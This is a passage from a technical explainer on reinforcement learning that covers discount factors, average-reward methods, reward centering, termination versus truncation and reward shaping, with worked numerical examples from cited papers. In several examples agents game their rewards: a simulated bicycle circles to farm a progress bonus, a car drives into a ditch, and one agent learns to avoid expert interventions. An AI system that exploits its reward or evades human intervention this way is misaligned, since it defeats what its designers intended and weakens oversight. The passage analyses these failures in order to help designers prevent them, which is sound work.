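At the crossing point, the effective horizon is about 12 steps, more than twice the length of the long loop, so a horizon that only just covers the delay is too short. The required γ also rises as the two averages get closer. If the long loop's last reward were 5.1, its average would still be higher, at 1.02, but its return would be higher only above γ ≈ 0.990. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar example, in which the agent picks the wrong loop below γ ≈ 0.803, and cites a proof by Anton Schwartz that a fixed γ can fail no matter how close it is to 1.

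Discounting can even make an agent ignore a goal it could easily reach. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes a line of six positions with the goal at one end. Walking there from the other end costs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on successive steps, while staying put costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the walk has a total cost of 15 and staying has an infinite cost. At γ = 0.9, the walk costs 11.43 and staying costs 1/(1−0.9) = 10, so the agent stays put. The two costs are equal at γ = 0.916, the same value as for the two loops, because both cases reduce to the same equation.

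### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. In the loop example, that policy is the long loop. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite problem has such a policy, and Grand-Clément and Petrik retrace the argument. For a fixed policy the Bellman equations are linear, so the value of a state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Only policies that take one fixed action in each state need to be considered, and a finite problem has finitely many of those. So there is some γ below 1 beyond which an optimal policy stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

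Below the last crossing it can change repeatedly. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the range of γ as a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions:

- The first pays 1 at once.
- The second pays 0, then 6, then −8, for a return of 6γ − 8γ².
- The third pays 0, then 8/3, then −16/9.

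The first action is best up to γ = 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again from 1/2 onward. A designer who tested only γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.6 would find the first action best both times and miss the range where the second is better. At γ = 3/4, the third action ties with the first, with a return of 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. Here it is 3/4, because an agent trained at that value might still settle on the third action.

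If designers knew this factor, they could train with any larger γ and be sure of the best long-run policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper bound on it from the number of states and the sizes of the numbers in the problem, but the bound is extremely loose. For the two loops, which need five states, it shows only that the Blackwell factor is at least 2.5 × 10^−50 below 1, while the real gap is 0.084.

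Later work has tightened the bounds, but some problems need a γ very close to 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, cite problems with random transitions in which the horizon at the Blackwell factor grows like 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states, so it doubles with every three extra states. For deterministic problems with whole-number rewards no larger than W, they cite a bound that grows far more slowly with n, under which a horizon of 8Wn³ is enough to guarantee the best average reward. For the two loops this is 6,000 steps, or γ ≈ 0.9998.

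A long horizon makes the problem slower to solve. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) points out that the bounds for two-player games are still too close to 1 to yield a fast algorithm, because the work grows with 1/(1−γ). For a single agent with a known model, Grand-Clément and Petrik show that linear programming still takes only polynomial time. An agent that learns from experience must learn the model before it can use this method.

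### Average reward and the differential return

The average reward of a policy is the long-run mean of its rewards:

r̄ = limit of (1/T) E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1}] as T grows

The average reward per step involves no discount factor, and it ranks the long loop above the short one by 1.2 to 1. But the rewards from any finite number of steps don't affect it. A policy that earns 100 points on its first step and 1 point per step afterwards has the same average as one that earns 1 point throughout, although only the first can be Blackwell-optimal.

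To improve its policy, an agent needs to know how each action affects future rewards relative to the average. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, define the differential return as

G_t = (r_t − r̄) + (r_{t+1} − r̄) + (r_{t+2} − r̄) + …

The expected differential return from a state is its differential value, which satisfies a Bellman equation without γ:

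V(s_t) = E[ r_t − r̄ + V(s_{t+1}) ]

On the long loop, the differences from the average are −1.2 four times and then +4.8. From the first step, the running sum is −1.2, −2.4, −3.6, −4.8, 0, and then repeats. The sum never settles, so mathematicians take its average, −2.4, as the value of the first state. The five states have values of −2.4, −1.2, 0, 1.2 and 2.4. Adding the same constant to all five values would also satisfy the equation, so only the differences between them matter.

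These values show that the long loop is better. An agent that normally follows the long loop and takes the short one once earns 1 instead of its usual 1.2, so it loses 0.2 points. An agent that normally follows the short loop averages 1, and one trip round the long loop earns it −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 5 = 1 point more than usual.

Schwartz introduced a learning method based on this idea, R-learning, in 1993. It resembles Q-learning, which moves each action value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, describe its two updates. The agent keeps an estimate ρ of the average reward and learns with step sizes α and β:

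Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r − ρ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

ρ ← ρ + β [ r + max Q(s′, ·) − max Q(s, ·) − ρ ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over actions. The agent makes the second update only when it took the action it currently rates best, since experimental actions would distort the average. Suppose all action values are 0, ρ is 1, and the agent collects the 6 points. With α = 0.1, the action's value rises by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. With β = 0.01, ρ then rises by 0.01 × (6 − 0.5 − 1) = 0.045. Subtracting ρ keeps the action values from growing without limit, but the designer must now tune two step sizes.

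When actions take different amounts of time, the designer has to decide whether to average reward per action or per unit of time. Suppose one job gives 10 points and takes five minutes, while another gives 4 points and takes one minute. The first gives more per job, but the second gives twice as much per minute. To maximise reward per minute, the agent subtracts ρ times the job's length from the job's reward, where ρ is the average reward per minute.

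Shtossel and colleagues propose estimating ρ with a modified harmonic mean of the rates from individual actions. This estimate does not always match their defined goal of total reward divided by total time. An agent that alternates between the two jobs earns 14 points in six minutes, or 2.33 per minute, but the harmonic mean of 2 and 4 is 2.67. By their theorem, the two figures agree only when the size of a reward is uncorrelated with the time taken per point.

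### Reward centering

Subtracting the average also helps agents that keep a discount factor. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a result of Blackwell's that splits a discounted value into three parts:

discounted value = r̄/(1−γ) + differential value + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

The first part is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect which action is best. But it can be very large, and an agent that starts with estimates of zero has to learn it separately for every state. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle of three states, A, B and C. The step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other steps give 0, so the average reward is 1 per step.

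| Value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Discounted and centered, γ = 0.9 | 1.07 | −1.03 | −0.04 |
| Discounted and centered, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

At γ = 0.99, the states have values of about 100 that differ by about 2. A small percentage error in each estimate could hide this difference. With centering, the agent subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, which removes the large part that the values have in common.

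The simplest estimate of the average reward is a running mean of the rewards received. This works when the agent learns about the policy it is following, but not when it follows one policy and learns about another. In one experiment, the policy of interest moved left or right with equal probability along a row of seven states and had an average reward of 0.25. The agent actually moved right 70 per cent of the time, towards the larger reward, and its running mean settled near 0.5. An error of 0.25 in the average shifts every value by 0.25/(1−γ), or 25 at γ = 0.99. Naik and colleagues therefore update the average with the temporal-difference error, much as R-learning does, which brought the estimate much closer to 0.25.

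They tested the method with Q-learning on a queue of jobs with priorities of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The agent earned a reward proportional to the priority of each job it accepted, but had a limited number of servers. Without centering, performance fell when γ was close to 1. Centering prevented this drop and matched or beat the ordinary method at every discount factor tested. At γ = 0.99, the typical size of the learned values was 267.91 without centering and 0.42 with it. At γ = 0.999, the figures were 1,434.47 and 0.51. Since the common part should grow about tenfold between the two, the ordinary agent had probably learned only about half of it at γ = 0.999 when training ended.

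Centering also makes learning insensitive to a constant added to every reward. The constant does not change the ranking of policies in a continuing task, but at γ = 0.999, adding 8 to each reward raises every discounted value by 8,000. Naik and colleagues added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to the rewards in the queueing task. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently across the five versions, while the centered method learned about equally well in all of them. In a game of catching falling fruit, ordinary Q-learning did well even with large discount factors until the researchers added a constant to the rewards.

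*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that centering improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm it tested. Average gains in reward per step ranged from about 9 to 158 per cent on simulated robots, and one average for Atari games was about 11 per cent. Percentage gains can look large when the original score is low, so the range is a better guide to how uneven the benefit is than to its typical size.

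The average-reward method does not work for episodic tasks. In the maze with a reward of −1 per step, subtracting the average makes every reward zero, so the robot gains nothing by leaving.

Centering also makes it easier to change γ during training. In the three-state cycle, moving from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the ordinary values by about 90 but changes the centered values by at most 0.06. Naik and colleagues suggest that an agent could start with a short horizon, which makes learning faster, and lengthen it as its predictions improve.

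Scheduling γ can be useful even without centering. In *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026) multiply each reward by 1−γ, so that the discounted values approach the average reward as γ approaches 1. They prove that otherwise ordinary Q-learning can then estimate the best average reward if the designer schedules the discount factor and the step size correctly. The number of samples needed for this estimate grows with the cube of h/ε, where ε is the permitted error and h is the gap between the highest and lowest differential values. Halving the error takes about eight times as many samples. Their bound for finding a good policy grows with the fifth power of h/ε. The proofs assume a simulator that can try every action in every state in each round, which a robot in a real building does not have.

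### Is the discounted return a proper objective?

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting should not define the goal of a continuing task. Sutton and Barto make a similar case in their textbook. The argument concerns function approximation, where an agent has too many states to store an action for each and uses a neural network or another compact formula instead. Changing the formula to improve the action in one state can worsen the action in another.

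In a discounted task, an optimal policy is one with the highest value in every state. Such a policy always exists when the agent can choose separately in each state, but it may not exist with function approximation. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, X and Y, that look the same to it. Action a gives a reward of 2 in X and 0 in Y, while action b gives 0 in X and 3 in Y. At γ = 0.5, always choosing a has a value of 2.67 from X and 1.33 from Y, while always choosing b has a value of 2 from X and 4 from Y. Action a is therefore better from X and b from Y, and mixing them randomly raises the value from one room only by lowering it from the other. If the agent stays longer in each room, the same conflict arises with γ close to 1.

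To rank these policies, the designer has to decide how much each state counts. For a continuing task, a natural weight is the share of time d(s) that the agent spends in state s under the policy. Averaging the Bellman equation with these weights gives

Σ d(s) V(s) = Σ d(s) r(s) + γ Σ d(s) E[V(next state)]

Here r(s) is the expected reward in state s, so the first term on the right is the average reward r̄. If the agent's current state has the distribution d, so does its next state, because d describes the long run. The last sum is therefore the same as the sum on the left. Calling that sum J,

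J = r̄ + γJ, so J = r̄/(1−γ)

In the three-state cycle at γ = 0.9, the values 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96 average 10, which is the average reward of 1 divided by 1 − 0.9. In the two rooms, the values average 2 under a and 3 under b, which are the average rewards of 1 and 1.5 divided by 0.5. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by J, the average value, gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, whatever γ is.

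This is consistent with the two loops, where the agent chose the lower average at γ = 0.9 because it compared values only at the point of choice. There, the long loop is worth 9.61 and the short one 10. The later states of the long loop are worth more, up to 14.65 just before the payment, and the mean over all five is 12. The agent's comparison does not count the time it would spend in those better states. Naik and colleagues conclude that for methods like Q-learning, γ changes the problem itself. They recommend maximising average reward directly, since training becomes unstable as γ approaches 1 and the designer does not know how close to 1 it must be.

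### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the designer can choose different weights. Most policy-gradient theory defines the goal as the expected discounted return from a given distribution of starting states. This objective ranks all policies, so the agent always has a defined quantity to maximise. In the two-room example with γ = 0.5, an agent that starts in X should choose a, and one that starts in Y should choose b. *Entropy Regularization with Discounted Future State Distribution in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) accepts that the best policy for one starting distribution may not be the best for another. Naik and colleagues object that a continuing agent may never see its starting state again, so that state deserves no special weight. This objection is strong for a chemical plant that runs for decades, but weak when workers return a robot to the same dock every night.

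Discounting can also reflect a real reason to prefer earlier rewards. An investor can earn interest on money received today, and a machine may break down before it collects a later reward. Here the interest rate or the failure rate determines γ, and the current state is the natural starting state. Average reward would be the wrong goal, because an agent could waste its first thousand steps without lowering its long-run average.

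A third defence of discounting is that γ can serve as a training setting, with lower values reducing noise. If each reward has independent noise with variance 1, the variance of the discounted return is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5.3 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. Suppose one action gives 1 point more immediate reward than another and has the same effect on later rewards. Measuring that advantage with a standard error of half a point takes about 42 runs of each action at γ = 0.9 and about 400 at γ = 0.99. Reward centering does not remove this noise, because it subtracts the same amount from every reward.

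A longer horizon also magnifies the effect of errors in an estimated model. If an agent's reward estimates are off by up to 0.01, its values can be off by up to 0.01/(1−γ), which is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99. With little data, training with a γ lower than the intended one may therefore produce a better policy, even when judged at the intended γ. Statisticians call this kind of restriction a regulariser. A lower γ also makes the agent neglect distant rewards, so the best γ for training depends on the amount of data. Rewards tuned to one γ may need retuning at another.

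This defence is compatible with the 2019 argument because it leaves γ out of the goal. The two sides disagree only about continuing tasks that have neither a natural starting point nor a real time preference. For those tasks, the identity J = r̄/(1−γ) is a reason to judge the trained agent by its average reward, whatever discount factor was convenient for training. The 2019 paper's title goes too far, however, because a discounted return from a specified start is a well-defined objective.

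### A mismatch in policy-gradient code

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy in the direction that increases the objective. For the discounted return from a starting state, that direction is the expected value of

Σ γ^t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) Q(s_t, a_t)

The term ∇log π(a_t | s_t) is the change in the parameters that makes action a_t more probable, and Q is the action's discounted value. Discounting therefore appears twice, inside Q and as the factor γ^t in front.

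Most modern methods leave out the factor γ^t in front of each step's term for greater stability and lower variance, according to *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023). At γ = 0.99, that factor is about 0.007 by step 500, so an agent that included it would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode. Philip Thomas noted in 2014 that without the factor, the update is no longer the gradient of the discounted return. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) reports that Nota and Thomas, in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019), concluded that it is not the gradient of any other function either.

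Leaving out the factor does no harm when the agent can choose separately in each state, because its choice in every state still improves, only at a different speed. It matters when states share parameters. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with states the agent cannot tell apart, where leaving out the factor leads to a much worse result.

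A three-step episode shows how this can happen. The first two steps look the same to the agent, so it must choose action a with the same probability at both. Choosing a at the first step earns 3 points at the third step. Choosing b at the second step earns 1 point immediately. With γ = 0.5, the advantage of a at the first step is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the advantage of b at the second is 1. The common update gives both steps equal weight, so it moves the policy towards b. The correct update multiplies the second advantage by 0.5, so it moves the policy towards a. Always choosing a gives a discounted return of 0.75 and a plain sum of 3, compared with 0.5 and 1 for always choosing b. The common update therefore ends at the worst policy by both measures. With γ closer to 1, this can also happen over longer delays.

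*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* defends the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, which is what most people want in an episodic task. On this view, γ is again a training setting, and raising it reduces the bias. In the three-step episode, the update moves towards a when 3γ² exceeds 1, which happens when γ is above about 0.577. A designer who uses this update should therefore check progress with the plain sum or the average reward, since the update does not follow the discounted return from the start.

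### Discounting that is not exponential

A constant γ gives exponential discounting. Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists use to describe human and animal choices, weights a reward t steps away by a factor such as 1/(1+t). This factor halves over the first step but falls by only about 1 per cent between steps 100 and 101.

This uneven decline causes preference reversals. Suppose an agent can have 6 points at one time or 10 points three steps later. When the smaller reward is ten steps away, it is worth 6/11 = 0.55 and the larger one 10/14 = 0.71, so the agent plans to wait. When the smaller reward is available immediately, it is worth 6 and the larger one 10/4 = 2.5, so the agent takes the smaller one. Its preference switches when the smaller reward is 3.5 steps away. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, the agent compares 6 with 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 whatever the delay, so it keeps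 to its plan.

A hyperbolic agent has no ordinary Bellman equation, because the relative value of two future rewards depends on when the agent compares them. The hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … also add up to infinity, so Naik and colleagues restrict hyperbolic discounting to tasks with a finite length. In those tasks, an agent can still use standard methods to estimate the hyperbolic value of a fixed policy, by learning ordinary values for several discount factors and averaging them. This works because the average of γ^t over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1+t).

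The same formula describes an agent that doesn't know the chance of stopping at each step and considers every γ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If this agent learns from experience, it does not reverse its preference. Surviving ten steps is evidence that γ is high, so the agent now gives a reward three steps away a weight of 11/14. The larger reward is then worth 7.86, and the agent waits for it. The reversal occurs only if the agent returns to its original beliefs about γ at every step.

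## How an episode ends

Discounting is equivalent to a random chance of stopping after each step, which the agent can't influence. In most episodic tasks, the agent can influence when the episode ends by reaching the goal, crashing or letting the time run out. When it has this influence, adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds c to the reward at each of the T steps of an episode. The return changes by

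c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^{T−1}c = c(1−γ^T)/(1−γ)

or by cT without discounting. If every episode has the same length, all returns change by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the agent's actions affect T, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes.

Suppose a robot car earns 10 points for reaching a goal 20 steps away and loses 5 points for driving into a ditch 2 steps away. To encourage speed, the designer subtracts k points per step. The return is 10 − 20k for the goal and −5 − 2k for the ditch, and the two are equal at k = 15/18, or about 0.83. If k is 1, the goal gives −10 and the ditch gives −7, so the car maximizes its return by driving straight into the ditch.

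If a bonus of 0.1 points per step replaces the cost, and the episode stops after 200 steps at the latest, a car that waits for the whole episode earns 20 points, while one that reaches the goal at step 20 earns 10 + 2 = 12. A car that waits beside the goal and enters it at step 200 earns the most, 30 points. Discounting weakens the incentive to delay. At γ = 0.99, finishing at step 20 is worth 10.08 and finishing at step 200 is worth 10.01, but any bonus above about 0.101 makes the delay worthwhile again.

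The constant can also be wrong when a program learns the reward from people's choices between pairs of short clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines the usual assumption that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. The two clips have the same length, so adding a constant to every reward changes both sums equally, and the new rewards fit the choices just as well. If the true reward is −1 per step until the goal, a learned reward of +1 per step fits equally well but makes an agent avoid the goal.

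*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes how to remedy this problem by continuing each finished episode with steps whose reward is fixed at zero. A clip can then include steps after the episode ends, and people's choices can show whether continuing the episode is better or worse than stopping. The paper suggests the problem may partly explain why researchers often force all episodes to be the same length.

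Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested the size of a survival bonus on a simulated two-legged walker. They trained it ten times with each of three bonuses per time step, 0, 1 and 5, and left the bonus out when comparing results. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward. With a bonus of 1 it learned to walk, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never took a step. The walker also gets the bonus while walking, so standing still is not necessarily the best policy with a bonus of 5. But early attempts at a step often end in a fall, and the walker then loses all the later bonuses.

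### Termination and truncation

An episode can also stop for reasons unrelated to the task. Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning environments, signals the two kinds of ending separately. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) defines termination as an end that depends on the state, such as success or a fall, and truncation as a cut-off by a time limit. No rewards remain after termination, whereas a truncated episode would have produced more if the program had kept running.

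Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later. If it is a truncation, the agent should drive as if the race will continue, which is slower but safer.

A learner that updates its estimates one step at a time should therefore move V(s_t) towards

r_t after termination

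r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) after truncation, and at every ordinary step

Bootstrapping means using an estimated value in place of rewards the agent has not yet received. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this pair of rules as standard practice for agents that learn from stored experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

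A pole-balancing agent shows what happens when code treats a time limit as a termination. Suppose the agent keeps the pole perfectly still and earns 1 point per step. At γ = 0.99, the balanced state has a value of 100. With a limit of T steps, one update in T now pulls the estimate towards 1, because the code assumes that nothing follows. The estimate settles where

V = 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)V

This gives about 91 for a limit of 1,000 steps, 67 for 200 steps and 34 for 50 steps. The mistake has the same effect as lowering γ. It is most harmful in states that a good policy reaches, since a poor policy drops the pole before the time limit.

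With a cost of 1 per step, the error has the opposite sign. A value of zero after a time-out is higher than the true value, so running out of time appears better than it is. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by continuing to count costs after a time-out. The robot moves to a new starting position, the goal stays in place, and the reset adds its own penalty. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20, three time-outs followed by success in 25 steps give a return of −385. The time limit then no longer affects the task, so the designer can choose whichever limit helps the robot find the goal.

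Vasan and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach a target with a cost for each step, and in two other versions with a reward for being close to the target or inside it. Learning was slower and less regular with the step cost. But over 30 runs, the final policies trained with it reached the target about three times as fast as the others in the easier task and twice as fast in the harder one. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the step cost, because episodes with the step cost ended when the arm came nearly to rest at the target, while episodes in the other two versions always lasted 1,000 steps.

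The reverse mistake is to treat a termination as a truncation. If the code adds an estimated value after the pole has fallen, a fall may not lower the return the agent learns from. The estimate can also be arbitrary, because the agent never acts from the fallen state and so never corrects it.

Training code also collects experience in fixed-length batches, which often end in the middle of an episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for calculating returns and advantages, handles the end of a batch separately from termination and truncation. In both of those cases, it prevents the next episode's rewards from being counted in the previous episode. The estimated value after a truncation must therefore be for the last state of the old episode, not the first state of the new one.

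For methods that learn from complete returns without bootstrapping, *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes running episodes past the nominal limit so that discounting makes the missing rewards negligible. If rewards are at most 1 in size and the episode runs for n extra steps, the missing part of the return from any step within the limit is at most γ^n/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, it takes 459 extra steps to bring this bound below 1.

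A termination can act as a penalty even when the designer intends none. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop an agent in the middle of a task. When the code treated these stops as terminations, the agent learned to avoid them above all else, and its success rate collapsed. The reward for avoiding stops was always zero, but each stop prevented the agent from collecting its other rewards. The researchers solved the problem by treating each stop as a truncation and using the next state's value in the update.

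### When remaining time belongs in the state

Some time limits are part of the task. For example, a delivery robot whose shift ends at six earns no reward for a parcel delivered at seven. The end of the shift is a termination, but the agent needs to know how much time is left, since the same position can be valuable at noon and worthless at one minute to six. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) show that leaving the remaining time out of the agent's input breaks the Markov property.

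A simple example has two states. In the first, the agent can wait for no reward or jump to the second for 1 point. In the second, it loses 1 point per step and cannot leave. In an episode of ten steps, jumping immediately gives 1 − 9 = −8, and jumping at the last step gives 1. An agent that knows how many steps remain waits nine steps and then jumps. Without that information, its best policy is never to jump, which gives 0.

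In another example, a grid has one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move costs 1 point, staying put is free, and episodes last three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents on it with Q-learning:

- The agent that knew the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there, and otherwise stayed put.
- The agent that treated the time limit as a truncation always headed for the more valuable goal, which is best when there is no real limit.
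- The ordinary agent, which treated the limit as a termination and could not see the clock, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was out of reach.

The ordinary agent's values explain its behaviour. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. In cells further away, a third of the updates happen at the time limit and include no future value, so the estimate for a move towards the goal is −1 + (2/3) × 0.99 times the value of the next cell. This gives 31.3 for a cell two moves away, 19.7 for three and 12.0 for four. But an agent four moves away cannot reach the goal in three steps, so it would lose 3 points by trying.

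Pardo and colleagues then tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, on 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps, and ran each task ten times. Adding the remaining time to the agent's input improved scores on several tasks. At γ = 0.99, the agent without this input often did as well at first but then levelled off, because better policies reached the time limit more often. Without discounting, its training often failed badly. On Hopper, a one-legged robot rewarded mainly for moving forward, the agent that knew the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end of a 300-step episode.

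Such a dive is useless to a robot that should keep going, so for this goal Pardo and colleagues did not give the agent a clock and bootstrapped at the time limit. An agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. They also trained agents to push a cube to a series of targets in episodes of 50 steps, then tested them for 1,000 steps. Bootstrapping again gave much better results than the ordinary method.

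How code handles time limits may also explain a problem that researchers had blamed on stored experience. Zhang and Sutton had found that agents learned worse when they kept a large store of past steps. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this in a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and a time limit of 200 steps, averaging over 30 runs. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, learning was much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference. Old steps are misleading when the code records time-outs as terminations, because the states in which time runs out change as the policy changes.

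Reda and colleagues confirmed the benefit of bootstrapping with TD3, a different learning method. The gains were largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, two robots that often reach the time limit. Failing to bootstrap matters less when agents rarely reach it. Pardo and colleagues also point out that an agent can sometimes infer the time from other observations, such as the distance it has covered.

### Imitation and the sign of a learned reward

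In imitation learning, the agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a reward set by the designer. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a given step came from the expert. The agent's reward is usually either −log(1−D) or log D, both of which increase with D. The first is never negative, so it works like a survival bonus, while the second is never positive, so it works like a per-step penalty.

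*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with an expert that goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. An imitator could instead go back from state 2 to state 1 once before repeating the expert's route. For this looping policy, the best discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal and D = 0 for the step back. With the positive reward and natural logarithms, the rewards for these steps are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the return is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the loop. The expert's route has the higher return only when γ is below about 0.73.

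The reward's sign alone can produce what looks like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the Hopper agent received the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of what the expert scored. Hopper's own reward includes a survival bonus, and a constant positive reward also rewards survival. On two tasks where a robot arm had to work quickly, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

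They fix this by learning a reward for the time after the episode ends. The discriminator scores the permanent final state, called the absorbing state, like any other state instead of giving it a reward of zero. If its reward is r_a per step, finishing adds γr_a/(1−γ) to the last reward. If r_a is 0.69 in the three-state example and the other rewards stay the same, the expert's route has a return of 69.7 and the loop has 69.0, because the expert reaches the absorbing state two steps earlier. With this change, the arm learned both tasks quickly.

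The absorbing state helps less when episodes can end in several ways. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) tested it on five grid tasks in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. In one task, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. They also tested the reward log D − log(1−D), which can be positive or negative. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

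| Learned reward | Empty room | Key and door | Four doors | Two doors in order | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| With absorbing state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Either sign | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With the absorbing state, the agent found the red door about as often as it would by chance. All four doors led to the same final state, whose large value could outweigh the difference between them. Each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each, and Jena and colleagues used their own version of the absorbing-state method, so the small gaps in the table mean little. A reward that can be positive or negative is also not always neutral in practice. Kostrikov and colleagues note that the discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent, so early rewards are mostly negative and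 the agent may learn to end episodes quickly.

### Setting a per-step reward

A designer can choose the sign and size of a per-step reward as follows.

1. List every way an episode can end, including running out of time, with its final reward and the number of steps it takes. Classify each one as a termination or a truncation. If the agent cannot affect the length, leave out the constant.
2. If the agent should finish quickly, use a step cost. Without discounting, keep it below the difference between the rewards for success and failure, divided by the difference in their lengths. Use the time that a half-trained agent needs to succeed. If the car first takes 100 steps to reach its goal, the highest safe cost falls from 0.83 to 15/98, or about 0.15.
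3. If staying in operation is the goal, use a bonus. If the agent should also finish something, any bonus rewards delay when there is no discounting. With discounting, a goal worth R is worth reaching promptly only if the bonus is below R(1−γ)/γ.
4. Make failure costly enough to outweigh what the agent can earn on the way to it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) requires the best return from an unsafe action to be lower than the worst return from staying safe. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and failure follows an unsafe action within 10 steps, a single penalty of about 10.6 is enough at γ = 0.99. When the designer cannot calculate the penalty in advance, the agent can estimate it during training, as in *ROSARL* (2023).
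5. Calculate the return for each item on the list with the γ used in training, and change the constant if quick failure or waiting comes out ahead of success. If the reward includes a potential, set it to zero at every terminal state, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends.

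## Rewarding progress without changing the task

A penalty for each step encourages an agent to finish quickly, but doesn't indicate where the goal is. If the only other reward comes at the goal, an untrained agent may wander for thousands of steps before it finds anything to learn from. Designers often add a shaping reward, which is an extra reward for progress. A poorly chosen shaping reward can change which behaviour is optimal. Designers can avoid this by calculating the shaping reward from a potential, a number they assign to each state.

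### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. To help it find the goal, they added a reward for progress. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, recount that the agent instead rode in a loop and collected this reward repeatedly. It gained reward while riding towards the goal and lost none while riding away, so each loop increased its total reward.

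The fault can be reproduced with only two places, one far from the goal and one near it. The agent can move back and forth between them, and from the near place it can also enter the goal, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. The designer adds 1 point for every step towards the goal. At γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal from the far place gives a return of 1 + 0.99 × 11 = 11.89. Moving back and forth forever earns rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.99²) = 50.25. For every γ above about 0.956, the agent gets a higher return by never reaching the goal.

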